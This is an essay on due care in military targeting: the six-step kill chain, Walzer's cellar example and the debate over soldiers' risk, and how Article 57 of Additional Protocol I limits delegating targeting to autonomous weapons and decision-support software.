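# Due care in military targeting and the limits it sets on delegating tasks to autonomous systems

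## What due care means and how an attack is carried out step by step

Due care, in the ethics of war, is the duty to take active steps to avoid harming civilians when attacking, even when this means accepting some risk or disadvantage. Besides not aiming at civilians, the people who plan and carry out an attack must check what they are about to hit, look for less harmful ways to attack, and stop when the facts change. Armed forces now delegate much of this work to machines. Programs sort drone video, rank possible targets and estimate blast damage, and some weapons select their own targets after launch. The question is which parts of an attack a machine can do while the attacker still takes due care.

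Firing the weapon comes near the end of an attack. By then, people have usually made many of the choices that determine whether civilians die.

### The rules an attacker has to follow

The legal counterpart of due care lies in international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. This law applies to AI as it does to any other means of warfare. The *Frequently asked questions* page on military AI from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists distinction, proportionality and precautions among the rules that any use of force must respect.

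Distinction means that attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by nature. A civilian truck or house can become one through its use, its location or the purpose a warring party intends for it, provided that it contributes effectively to military action and that destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. If an army requisitions a truck to carry rockets, the truck can be a military objective for as long as that use lasts. Distinction also protects people who are hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds, sickness or capture.

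Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The attacker must forecast both the harm and the advantage, which have no common unit.

The law requires feasible precautions before and during an attack, meaning specific steps that are practically possible in the circumstances. One of them is verification, which means checking before the attack that the intended target is lawful. Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, adds a wider duty of constant care in all military operations. Due care is the broadest of these ideas, an ethical duty that includes the legal ones.

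### One truck, six steps

United States forces divide an attack on a target that emerges during operations into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force describes the steps in detail in its public *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. Doctrine is official guidance on how a competent staff ought to work, and a crew in difficult conditions may do less.

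In a hypothetical farming valley, one army launches rockets from flatbed trucks it has taken over. The opposing army runs its air campaign from an air operations center, a headquarters that directs aircraft and sensors across the region. Ten minutes after a launch, a drone's camera shows a flatbed truck leaving an orchard with a long object under a tarpaulin. The object could be a launch rail or irrigation pipe.

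Spotting the truck is the find step. Commanders set priorities in advance, and analysts mark out the areas where targets are likely to appear. The Air Force tells commanders to anticipate what their sensors may collect and not to ask for unfocused detection. Here the staff have asked for long vehicles moving near launch sites, and the truck fits that description. This step yields only a nomination, which is a possible target that deserves a closer look. Harmless civilian vehicles may also fit the description, and at harvest time they could be most of the traffic on the road. Whoever wrote the search criteria has already determined which drivers come under suspicion.

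In the fix step, the staff turn more sensors on the truck to identify and locate it precisely enough to permit an attack. They also estimate how long it will remain exposed. The main task is positive identification, which can draw on visual recognition, electronic signals or other physical signatures. American staff also work through up to three levels of combat identification. They determine whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of platform it is, and then, when possible, its intent.

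Knowing a target's type is nearly enough to establish that a tank is a military objective, but it helps very little with the truck, because the army and the farmers use the same trucks. The Air Force distinguishes between physical and functional characteristics. Physical characteristics are features that the senses or sensors can pick up, such as a shape or a heat signature. Functional characteristics concern what a target does, and these usually "cannot be directly observed", so analysts have to infer them, sometimes with a fair amount of speculation. Whether a requisitioned truck is a military objective depends on its function. Deciding whether it is civilian in the fix step therefore means applying the principle of distinction, by determining whether someone is using the truck for war at that moment.

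Next the staff track the truck, keeping sensors on it continuously while they refine the identification. If it passes under trees and they can't be sure that the truck coming out the other side is the same one, they may have to repeat the fix step and possibly the find step, because what they learned about the first truck doesn't apply to a lookalike. Tracking can also reveal new facts. Analysts can run recorded video backwards to see where the truck came from, and an ammunition store would suggest something different from a barn full of pipe. The truck may also stop and pick up a family, so the staff need to know who is in or near it now and who will be near it when a weapon could arrive.

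By the target step, the staff already have a target. They now decide what effect they want, choose a weapon and obtain approval. They check the law, the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when forces may use force) and the no-strike list. They also estimate collateral damage (unintended harm to civilians and their property). The Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps. If the truck has parked beside a row of market stalls, the staff might choose a smaller warhead, wait for the truck to drive on, or give up the attack.

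The target step therefore produces a plan of attack and a forecast of harm. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), a study of NATO practice that draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, describes the forecast as an estimate that informs the commander's judgement of proportionality. A program can calculate how far fragments from a given bomb will travel, but even a very precise calculation cannot determine whether the expected deaths would be excessive for the sake of destroying one rocket launcher.

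In the engage step, someone takes a last look at the target to confirm that it is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. The operations center monitors what follows. The question at this step is whether everything the staff concluded a few minutes earlier is still true. If the missile needs forty seconds to arrive and a school bus pulls up behind the truck after ten, somebody has to notice and have both the authority and the technical means to divert the missile.

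The next step is assessment, in which sensors collect information about the result and the staff compare it with the effect they wanted. For a fleeting target, they may have to recommend quickly whether to strike again. The Air Force's short description of this step is about effects on the target. Ekelhof adds a second purpose, judging whether the attack was lawful, and observes that harm to civilians may not be apparent after an air attack, so someone may have to check on the ground. Video of a burning truck can confirm that the truck will not move again, but it may not show who was in the cab or what was under the tarpaulin. A second strike needs its own checks, since a wounded soldier beside the wreck may be hors de combat and the people running towards it may be civilians who live nearby.

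### Days to check, or minutes

The truck is a case of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that staff identify too late to include in the day's plan, while deliberate targeting deals with those they know about in time. The Air Force usually takes 72 to 96 hours to develop an air tasking order, the document that assigns missions to aircraft, and each order usually covers 24 hours of flying. Around five orders are in progress at any moment, at stages ranging from setting objectives to assessment. Planners can put most mobile targets into an order if they learn of them early enough, so the Air Force considers it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with moving ones.

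A planned attack goes through many checks before any aircraft takes off. Ekelhof describes a six-phase NATO cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. All six steps of the kill chain take place in the fifth phase, mission planning and execution. The Department of Defense (2018) placed its dynamic targeting steps in the same phase in an edition of its joint doctrine that it has since replaced.

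Most of the scrutiny happens in the second phase, target development. Analysts study how an enemy system works as a whole. For something like an oil refinery, this can take months and may need outside experts. Others then vet the target by checking that the intelligence is correct and that the target performs the function the analysts attribute to it. The next step, validation, is to ask whether attacking the target serves the commander's objectives, whether the attack is lawful, what collateral damage is likely, and what would happen if nobody attacked. Working groups review the file several times. A board that typically includes a legal adviser considers the target, and the commander approves it, rejects it, or suspends it for lack of intelligence.

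The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, warned in a 2016 manual that failures of diligence in target development can, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies. The manual came to light through the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*.

None of this guarantees a correct decision. A target's file can become outdated between approval and attack, which is why Ekelhof treats target development as continuous. Forces that enter a war with few prepared targets may also run out within days or weeks, after which they mostly react to targets as they appear.

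According to the Air Force, dynamic targeting follows the same steps as deliberate targeting but with different timing. Staff may have to finish within minutes, so they run steps in parallel. When an armed drone detects the target itself, its crew may complete the find and fix steps almost at once, and the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval process. The Air Force acknowledges that staff then have less time to coordinate, give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, and may divert an aircraft whose bombs do not suit the job. For the truck by the market stalls, that could mean a jet that took off to hit a bunker and carries only large bombs. The Air Force lists collateral damage among the resulting risks and asks commanders to weigh these against the risk of missing the target.

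The law requires precautions that are feasible in the circumstances, so a shortage of time reduces the precautions an attacker must take. But the cause of the shortage matters. An attacker has only a few minutes when a truck is about to fire a rocket, though it may have hours when the truck is driving home. A staff that hurries out of routine in the second case cannot fairly attribute its lack of time to the circumstances.

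Faster software could help or hurt here, depending on whether commanders use the saved hours for more checking or more attacks. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that AI tools could let air forces revisit the decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning daily sorties while keeping quality and human judgement. That is plausible for the clerical parts of the work.

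### Three ways of handing work to a machine

Commanders already delegate steps of an attack to other people. An air operations center may pass the authority to engage to an aircrew, along with criteria the crew must satisfy before releasing a weapon. So an attacker does not breach due care merely by letting someone else perform a step. Due care depends on whether the delegate can make the judgement that the step requires, and on who answers for the result. The ICRC holds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. Assessing whether a machine can make the required judgement is easier if we separate three things that people tend to group together as "AI in targeting".

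A machine may sense or calculate. For example, tracking software can keep a box around the truck on a screen, and a program can estimate how many of the market stalls a given bomb would damage. Militaries have relied on such tools for years. Ekelhof mentions the Capability Analysis Tool, which estimates how effective a weapon will be, and DCiDE, which estimates collateral damage. A person still has to decide what the estimate means for the attack.

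A machine may also make recommendations. A decision support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information or targets for a person who then decides. In the valley, such a system might flag the truck as a probable launcher, rank it above two other vehicles and suggest an aircraft. A prominent American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It was in use in every US combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The line between calculating and recommending is thin, because a tired officer will very likely treat a calculation such as "launcher, 91%", printed next to the truck, as advice.

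A machine that both selects and strikes targets is an autonomous weapon system. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's policy on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, defines one as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). The ICRC's definition is nearly the same. The US definition expressly includes weapons that a supervisor can override, as long as they need no further human input to attack.

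An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, a general pattern of sensor readings that it treats as a target. The pattern can be narrow, as with Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s and detects and attacks radar emitters. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* counts the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. In the valley, a commander might send up a munition to circle for an hour and strike any flatbed carrying a long load. Nobody would then look at this particular truck. The munition would find, fix, track and engage it by itself, and any care the commander took would have been in choosing the profile, the area and the hour beforehand.

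A weapon that automatically tracks a target chosen by a person usually does not count as autonomous. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it can engage only the "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that can circle before it dives, fit this description. Just Security reports that the operator picked the target and the munition could pursue it even after losing its data link.

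The category is harder to apply to groups. The same article gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets. Due care also depends on whether someone can call off the attack, which the legal label does not take into account. A munition that has lost its link may be following the truck that an analyst carefully identified, but nobody can call it off when the school bus pulls up.

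Ekelhof objects more fundamentally that the debate about autonomous weapons starts too late in the targeting process. People select targets across several phases, often long before anyone uses a weapon, and by the article's estimate intelligence staff perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. A program that put the truck on a watch list on Monday may have contributed more to its destruction than the guidance system that steered the missile on Thursday. Yet the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a surveillance drone that searches the valley and singles out trucks by itself.

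Since Ekelhof wrote in 2018, American practice has moved towards the early steps that the article is concerned with. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report on a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and has not published. Under the existing procedures a human operator initiates each action, while the new text envisages AI starting some of the steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own. That statement and the report of the new text can both be true, because software that points a second camera at the truck without anyone asking is not an autonomous weapon, but it does affect which driver the staff spend the next ten minutes examining.

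One proposal is to allow machines more freedom early in the sequence and less towards the end. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, would give more latitude to systems that aggregate intelligence and classify sensor data, and would require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. That works well enough for a radar, which can be identified by its emissions. But the truck is labelled a "launcher" or a "farm vehicle" at the classification step, and an officer who approves the strike three minutes later may have little more than that label to go on.

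## The cellar example: how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians

An officer who has only a label to go on could often learn more about the truck by sending someone closer to look, but that person may come under fire. Soldiers had to weigh their own safety against that of civilians long before they had targeting software. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer bases his account of due care on a First World War incident from the memoir of Frank Richards, an enlisted British soldier.

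Richards's unit was clearing a French village where German soldiers might be hiding in the cellars. The prudent method was to throw grenades in first and look around afterwards. But some of these cellars held civilians, so the soldiers shouted down before throwing. At one cellar Richards and another man shouted twice and heard nothing. They were about to pull the pins when a young woman cried out and came up the steps. She and her family had been there for days and had been too frightened to answer. If she had kept quiet, Richards wrote, "we would have innocently murdered them all".

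If the soldiers had killed the family, they would have been innocent only because they had shouted first. On Walzer's reading, Richards thought that killing the family without a warning would have been simply murder. But shouting put him in danger, since any Germans in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer thinks Richards did what we expect of a soldier, not something heroic.

### Double effect, and why not intending harm is too little

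The moral doctrine that people most often apply to such cases would have let Richards throw his grenades without a word. Catholic thinkers of the Middle Ages developed the doctrine of double effect for acts that have a good effect and a bad one. In Walzer's version, a soldier may do something that is likely to kill civilians if four conditions hold:

1. The act is good in itself or at least indifferent, which in war means that it is a legitimate act of war.
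2. Its direct effect is morally acceptable, such as the death of enemy soldiers or the loss of their supplies.
3. The soldier aims only at the acceptable effect. The civilian deaths are neither one of his goals nor a means to them.
4. The good effect is good enough to compensate for the bad one. This is the requirement of proportionality.

The third condition matters most. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, explains it with two bombers. One bombs civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender, so his plan depends on their deaths. The other bombs a munitions factory and kills people who live nearby, but his plan would have worked just as well if nobody had lived there. Under the doctrine, the first bombing is wrong and the second may be excusable.

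A soldier who throws a grenade into every cellar without warning can pass all four tests. Clearing the village is a legitimate act of war. He wants to kill or disable enemies, capture the village sooner and reduce the danger to himself. Killing families serves none of these purposes, so he doesn't aim at it. Over many cellars, the harm to civilians may be proportionate to the military gain. Walzer concludes that the tests are too easy to pass.

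Part of the trouble is that intentions are easy to adjust. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, mocks the idea that a soldier could avoid a war crime by closing his eyes, concentrating on the military target and then doing what he was going to do anyway. Schwenkenbecher (2014), in *Collateral Damage and the Principle of Due Care*, takes an extreme case from the philosophers Tony Coady and David Lewis. A leader considers destroying an enemy city with a nuclear missile to deter further attacks on her own. She only needs the enemy commander to see the missile's flight and the flash and draw the obvious conclusion, so supposedly she doesn't intend the deaths. Coady calls this reasoning "dotty" and asks for a common-sense view of what people intend. Common sense rules out the leader's excuse, but not that of a soldier who throws a grenade without warning and sincerely has no wish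 to kill a family.

Walzer therefore adds to the third condition that the soldier must also know what harm he may do and try to minimize it, "accepting costs to himself". The soldier now needs two intentions, one to achieve the military aim and another to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible. He must act on the second intention, for example by shouting down the stairs, because merely holding it in mind is not enough. Proportionality remains a separate test, which an attack may fail even after the attacker has taken every care. He must still take care when the attack passes that test.

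Sparing civilians can put soldiers in serious danger. Walzer quotes, without vouching for it, a British journalist's account of American troops in Korea. In the account, a battalion that came under fire from a hillside responded with tanks and aircraft, and a platoon worked its way round to the enemy position only after more than an hour. Walzer thinks the platoon should have gone first, because the bombardment protected the soldiers by killing whoever lived nearby. He thinks better of the Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France during the Second World War. They flew very low, which made their bombing more precise but put them in more danger.

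Walzer adds that soldiers need not take risks that would almost certainly doom the operation or bring losses too heavy for it to be repeated. In 1943 the Allies sent commandos instead of bombers against the heavy water plant at Vemork in Norway, which mattered to the German atomic programme, because a raid was less likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American aircraft bombed the plant and killed twenty-two Norwegian civilians. Walzer thinks that by then double effect justified the bombing.

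### The dispute over how much risk soldiers owe

Soldiers can accept many levels of risk between shouting at a cellar door and making a suicidal raid. Two Israelis, the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin, required much less risk of soldiers than Walzer did. As Luban summarizes their 2005 article, an army should put the safety of civilians who are its own nationals, or who live under its effective control, above that of its soldiers, but put its soldiers' safety above that of other civilians.

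Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit answered in 2009 with a story about a kibbutz that Hezbollah fighters have seized. Israeli soldiers must retake it, and they must accept some risk to themselves to spare the Israeli hostages. Margalit and Walzer then change who the hostages are: American Jews who came to support Israel, Americans who came to protest against it, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought in as human shields. They argue that the soldiers may not take less care in any of these cases. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* quotes and criticizes their guideline, which is to fight around foreign civilians "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

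Kasher and Yadlin replied in a letter that The New York Review of Books (2009) printed with a rejoinder. They denied holding that "our" soldiers always come before "their" civilians, and called the kibbutz a straw man because it lies in territory that Israel controls. They accepted Walzer's revised condition, but did not think a "cost" had to involve danger. In its 2008–09 operation in Gaza, they said, the Israeli army had dropped leaflets, fired non-lethal warning shots and made more than 150,000 warning phone calls. They argued that once an army has made such efforts in territory it doesn't control, the state is not justified in risking its soldiers' lives for the civilians who remain. In their view, a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and the state owes him an explanation for every danger it sends him into.

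Margalit and Walzer answered that an army doesn't control ground it still has to attack, and that warnings never get everyone out. Some people are too old or sick to leave, some are looking after them, and some have nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare these people has to find out whether they are still there, which is usually dangerous. Richards's cellar example supports Margalit and Walzer, because the family heard the warnings but stayed out of fear, as they might have done if warned by phone.

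Walzer asked soldiers to accept "some risk" to spare civilians, provided that it didn't endanger the mission. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) object that a large force can't operate if every commander has a private idea of what "some" means. They add that a warning or a search gives away surprise, so the extra risk tends to endanger the mission, and they place the main responsibility on the fighters who hide among civilians. These are serious objections, especially the one about surprise. But Kasher and Yadlin's own distinction between "justified" and "excessive" risk is no more precise than Walzer's phrase, and the law is also vague, since it requires feasible precautions without defining how much danger is feasible.

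Luban separates two duties to protect people. An army has a special duty to protect its own citizens from the enemy, but everyone has a duty to protect all bystanders from violence they themselves commit. Nobody thinks that a driver may be less careful abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their own people that they wouldn't take for others, as long as they accept the same minimum risk to spare any civilian. This seems right, and it rules out ranking civilians by nationality, but it doesn't establish how high the minimum is. McMahan adds in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* that priority for soldiers' safety could be justified at most for those fighting a just war.

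To work out how much risk soldiers must accept, Luban assigns invented numbers to the cellar example. If a family is in the cellar, they survive if Richards shouts and are killed or injured if he doesn't. If Germans are in the cellar, shouting gives him a fifty percent chance of death or injury, while throwing without warning gives him none. Luban divides the risk that silence adds for civilians by the risk it removes for the soldier, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2:1. But Richards doesn't know who is in the cellar. If only one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, shouting exposes him to a risk of 0.5 × 0.1, or five percent, and the ratio becomes 20:1. A soldier who keeps silent at that ratio is giving extreme weight to his own safety.

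Luban scales down the soldier's risk by the probability of meeting Germans, but he doesn't scale down the civilians' risk by the probability that civilians are there. In the village above, scaling both gives 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18:1, which doesn't change the conclusion. But in a village where nine occupied cellars in ten hold Germans, Luban's method gives about 2.2:1, while scaling both gives 0.1 ÷ 0.45, or roughly 0.2:1. If each civilian cellar holds five people, scaling both gives about 1.1:1. The risk Richards must accept therefore depends heavily on how often families hide in cellars and how many people are in each one, and taking care includes having a decent estimate of both.

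The size of the soldier's risk matters as well as the ratio. Luban thinks a fifty percent chance of death or injury is more than anyone can demand of a soldier, whatever the ratio, so Richards would have been a hero if he had shouted at those odds. A five percent chance may be a fair demand. Walzer told Luban that he had assumed the real danger was minimal. Luban treats a 1:1 ratio as the limit on the risk soldiers may shift onto civilians, and argues that they should usually shift less, because they create the danger and because accepting risk is part of their profession.

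### When nobody foresaw the harm

Double effect covers harm that the attacker foresees. Many civilians die because the attacker didn't know they were there, and Schwenkenbecher argues that the doctrine doesn't apply to these deaths. She sorts unintended harm by what the attacker knew. A soldier who is practically certain that a family is in the cellar and attacks anyway kills them knowingly. If he knows only that a family may well be there, he acts recklessly. If he has no idea, but would have known if he had made reasonable inquiries, he is negligent. If no reasonable inquiry would have warned him, he is oblivious, and Schwenkenbecher doesn't blame him as long as he took some precautions.

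Schwenkenbecher's main claim is that negligent killing may be as hard to excuse as killing that the attacker foresaw. Otherwise, a soldier who deliberately avoided learning whether the village had been evacuated would be in a better position than Richards, who had to shout because he knew about the civilians. She therefore asks of every unintended death whether the attacker met a high standard of care, including the duty to find out. She also holds that the burden an attacker must bear rises with the probability of harm.

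Schwenkenbecher says only that the negligent soldier may be as bad as the one who knows, not that he always is. Coady, on whom she relies, thinks the blame for negligence is often of a different order from the blame for deliberate killing. For an army, though, the duty to find out may matter more than the exact degree of blame, because an army can decide in advance how much its soldiers will know when they reach the door.

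### Sending a machine to the cellar

Suppose the army sends a small tracked robot to the cellar instead of Richards, with a camera, a loudspeaker and a grenade.

Walzer's revised condition seems not to fit the robot. It can't accept risk to itself, since it has no life to lose, and it has no intention of killing or sparing anyone. In a passage that Luban quotes, Margalit and Walzer say that the intention to spare civilians shows "only through the risks the soldiers themselves accept". Taken literally, this would mean that an attack by machine could never show due care.

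Leveringhaus discusses the related complaint that a machine has no "skin in the game" and doesn't grasp what a life is worth. He replies that NATO's pilots over Kosovo in 1999 bombed from 15,000 feet without seeing their targets, and probably weren't thinking much about the value of life either. The comparison shows that machines aren't new in this respect, but not that the high-altitude bombing was acceptable, and anyone who admires the low-flying French pilots will have doubts about it.

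A better reply is that Richards accepted the danger because shouting from the doorway was the way to find out who was in the cellar. If he could have found out by lowering a mirror on a stick from behind a wall, nobody would insist that he stand in the doorway. Taking care often involves risk, but care is no worse for involving less of it. An army that sends a robot instead does lose a kind of proof that it is serious, because a precaution that endangers the person who takes it is hard to fake. If the army risks only hardware, it has to show that it is serious in some other way, for instance by letting a target escape when the robot can't tell who is there.

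The argument for using robots starts from the same fact, that a robot has no life to lose. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, presents it on behalf of advocates such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A soldier who can't tell whether a young man is about to shoot or is only cleaning his rifle is in danger while he hesitates, and we can't reasonably expect him to walk up and check. A robot can go closer, look, listen and hold its fire. If it is destroyed doing this, nobody on the attacker's side has died. Wood admits in a note that the money for a replacement could have helped people elsewhere, but he doubts that this outweighs a life. So we should expect a robot to take more risks than a soldier. A robot also doesn't get angry. Wood cites an American military survey from Iraq in 2006 in which soldiers and marines with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically.

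Both sides of the older dispute support this argument. When a robot can check the cellar, silence spares the soldier almost no risk, so under Luban's ratio even a small added risk to civilians becomes very hard to justify by the need to protect the force. Kasher and Yadlin want the state to justify the danger a soldier faces, but here the robot takes the soldier's place. Their doctrine already requires an army to reduce civilian harm where this endangers neither the mission nor its soldiers. Walzer lists the available technology among the factors that determine how much risk an attacker may impose. On either view, an army that had such a robot but threw grenades without using it would find it hard to defend itself.

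The duty has limits, however. The soldiers behind the robot may have to wait in an exposed street while it looks around, and if they lose their only robot, they will have to clear the next cellar themselves. Caution can also let a real enemy escape and kill someone later.

Waiting also helps only if the machine, or somebody watching through its camera, can interpret what it finds. A robot that shouted twice, registered no reply and then threw its grenade would have followed Richards's procedure exactly and killed the family. Going down the stairs would be better, but the robot might then find several people crouching in the dark and have to tell whether they were a family or soldiers taking shelter. In 2022, Leveringhaus thought that machines could not reliably determine whether an individual was a lawful target, and expected armies to use autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as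 tanks, radars and submarines.

The argument so far also doesn't require the robot to choose whom to kill, because a robot that a soldier steers from behind a wall is just as expendable. Autonomy is useful when the radio link fails or events move too fast for the operator, but in a cellar the cautious response to a lost link is to stop. Being expendable also doesn't make a weapon careful. A missile is expendable, and the munition circling over the valley can wait only as long as its fuel lasts.

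Wood goes further and uses the advocates' own premises to argue against them. If a robot aims so well and can take such risks, it should be able to disable enemy soldiers without trying to kill them, and the law forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Where killing is necessary, the robot can ask a human overseer. Wood concedes that the legal part of this argument fails if robots that aim to kill are more effective, and a bullet in the leg can easily be fatal where there are no medics. The argument works rather well for the cellar, though, because a robot that can wait at the top of the stairs until the people below come out has little need to use a grenade.

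### Who owes the care

A robot cannot perform a duty of due care. Wood insists that autonomous weapons are weapons and not a new class of soldier, and he cites the roboticist Noel Sharkey's remark that these machines are closer to a washing machine than to the Terminator. A robot has no intentions, but neither does a grenade, and that does not excuse the person who throws it. The second intention that Walzer asks for must belong to the people who build the robot, write its instructions and deploy it.

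Even for human soldiers, Luban thinks it makes more sense to look to the officers who write the rules of engagement for this decision than to the man at the door, because the officers have time to reflect and their own lives aren't at stake. For a robot, such officers and its designers would have to decide how long it waits after an unanswered shout, whether it goes down to look, what it does when the situation is unclear, and who can call it back. An observer could judge from those settings whether anyone meant to spare the family, much as Walzer judges Richards's intentions by his shouting.

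Moving the decision away from the cellar door can still remove a chance for restraint. Leveringhaus points out that a soldier may refuse to kill out of pity or mercy even when he has permission, while an autonomous weapon that has selected a person will carry out its program. Richards was seconds from pulling the pin when he heard a voice. A programmer could make a robot stop for a voice, but would have to anticipate that and other signals, such as crying or a knock on a pipe. Leveringhaus doesn't consider this loss decisive. He accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh it, but leaves it to defenders of such weapons to show that the weapons would save that many.

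He is more critical of the idea that nobody is responsible when an autonomous weapon does something its operators didn't expect. They knew that it might behave unpredictably, and they chose to impose that risk on whoever was nearby. Schwenkenbecher's categories can be applied to the people who send the robot. A commander who never asked how it treats a silent cellar is negligent. One who knows that it sometimes throws when it shouldn't, and sends it anyway without further precautions, is reckless. If he sends robots of that type to a thousand cellars with families in them, knowing that they make a fatal mistake in one out of a hundred, he can be practically certain that some of those families will die. He can't say which ones, but their deaths aren't accidental in the way that a single soldier's mistake at one door might be.

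## Article 57: whether the law requires a human to take precautions

International law also places the duty of care on people, not on their weapons. Lawyers disagree about how much of this care people may delegate to a machine, and much of the disagreement concerns Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the main treaty provision on precautions in attack. The article contains one general duty and six specific ones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* pairs each duty with a rule of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

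| Duty | Clause of Article 57 | Customary rule | Targeting steps it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 1 | 15 | All six, and the preparation before them |
| Verify that the target is lawful | 2(a)(i) | 16 | Find, fix, track, target |
| Choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm | 2(a)(ii) | 17 | Target |
| Refrain from a disproportionate attack | 2(a)(iii) | 18 | Target |
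| Cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful | 2(b) | 19 | Track, engage |
| Give effective advance warning | 2(c) | 20 | Target, before engaging |
| Choose the objective that endangers civilians least | 3 | 21 | Find, target |

### What each duty asks of the attacker

Constant care applies to all military operations. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, quoted in Jensen (2020), *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, these include any activity that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". So the duty covers work done long before anyone spots a truck. In the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, law professor Asaf Lubin gives the example of target banks, which are collections of files on places an army may want to bomb. A building listed as a weapons store may since have become a kindergarten, so the army has to keep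 checking its files. Lubin also derives a set of data protection rules from the same clause, though one sentence is limited support for them. In the farming valley, constant care would cover the search criteria. If the staff wrote them in spring and the harvest has since filled the roads with flatbeds, somebody has to notice the change.

The duty to verify matters most for finding, fixing and tracking. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no special protection covers it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides which legal category the target belongs to, and confirms that the target about to be hit is the one that was checked. Sari calls the last task individuation. For the truck,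 finding and fixing supply the information, tracking keeps the individuation valid, and the formal legal assessment comes in the target step.

The second task, assessing the information's reliability, is easy to skip. An officer who reads "launcher, 91%" on a screen has gathered information, but he hasn't assessed its reliability unless he knows how often the system mislabels flatbeds as launchers in farming country. Sari notes that the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* puts a review of accuracy and reliability first in its list of feasible precautions.

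The duty to choose a suitable weapon and the duty to refrain from a disproportionate attack both belong to the target step and presuppose a particular target. For example, estimating the harm from hitting a truck requires knowing which truck it is and what is parked beside it. Deciding whether an attack is disproportionate also calls for a value judgement.

If two launchers offer a similar military advantage and one stands next to the market stalls, the attacker must choose the other. This duty also depends on the find step, because the staff can't compare targets if the search stops at the first match.

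Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Richards's shout into the cellar was such a warning. Circumstances usually do not permit one when the target is a truck about to fire a rocket. An autonomous weapon can make it harder to give a warning, because a commander who doesn't know what the weapon will strike may not know whom to warn.

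An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is unlawful or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Jensen points out that some attacks cannot be recalled after launch, and quotes two defence analysts who observe that this has been true since humans first threw rocks. The comparison is weaker for weapons that fly longer, because more can become apparent before they strike. A rock is in the air for a second or two, while the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, can search for more than two hours. According to its manufacturer, the Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting, but that would not protect a school bus parked beside a radar that is still switched on. Jensen accepts that autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack, whether the evidence comes from outside or from their own sensors.

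### Who is bound

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party. Customary law still binds both countries, and Jensen, who is sympathetic to autonomous weapons, treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as custom that binds every state.

The duty of constant care is less securely established as customary law. Lubin considers it custom beyond doubt and relies on the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which found in *Kupreškić* (2000) that no state appeared to contest it. But the tribunal was discussing Articles 57 and 58 together, so its finding supports the constant care clause less specifically than Lubin suggests. Lubin also quotes the military lawyer Michael Schmitt, who calls it an open question whether the clause restates custom and considers its meaning in concrete situations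 uncertain.

The duties in Article 57 can apply to soldiers of low rank as well as to commanders. At the conference that negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could carry them out. Most delegations wanted a single provision that would also cover a junior officer in close combat. The British military manual now extends responsibility to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", if they have some discretion in how they attack.

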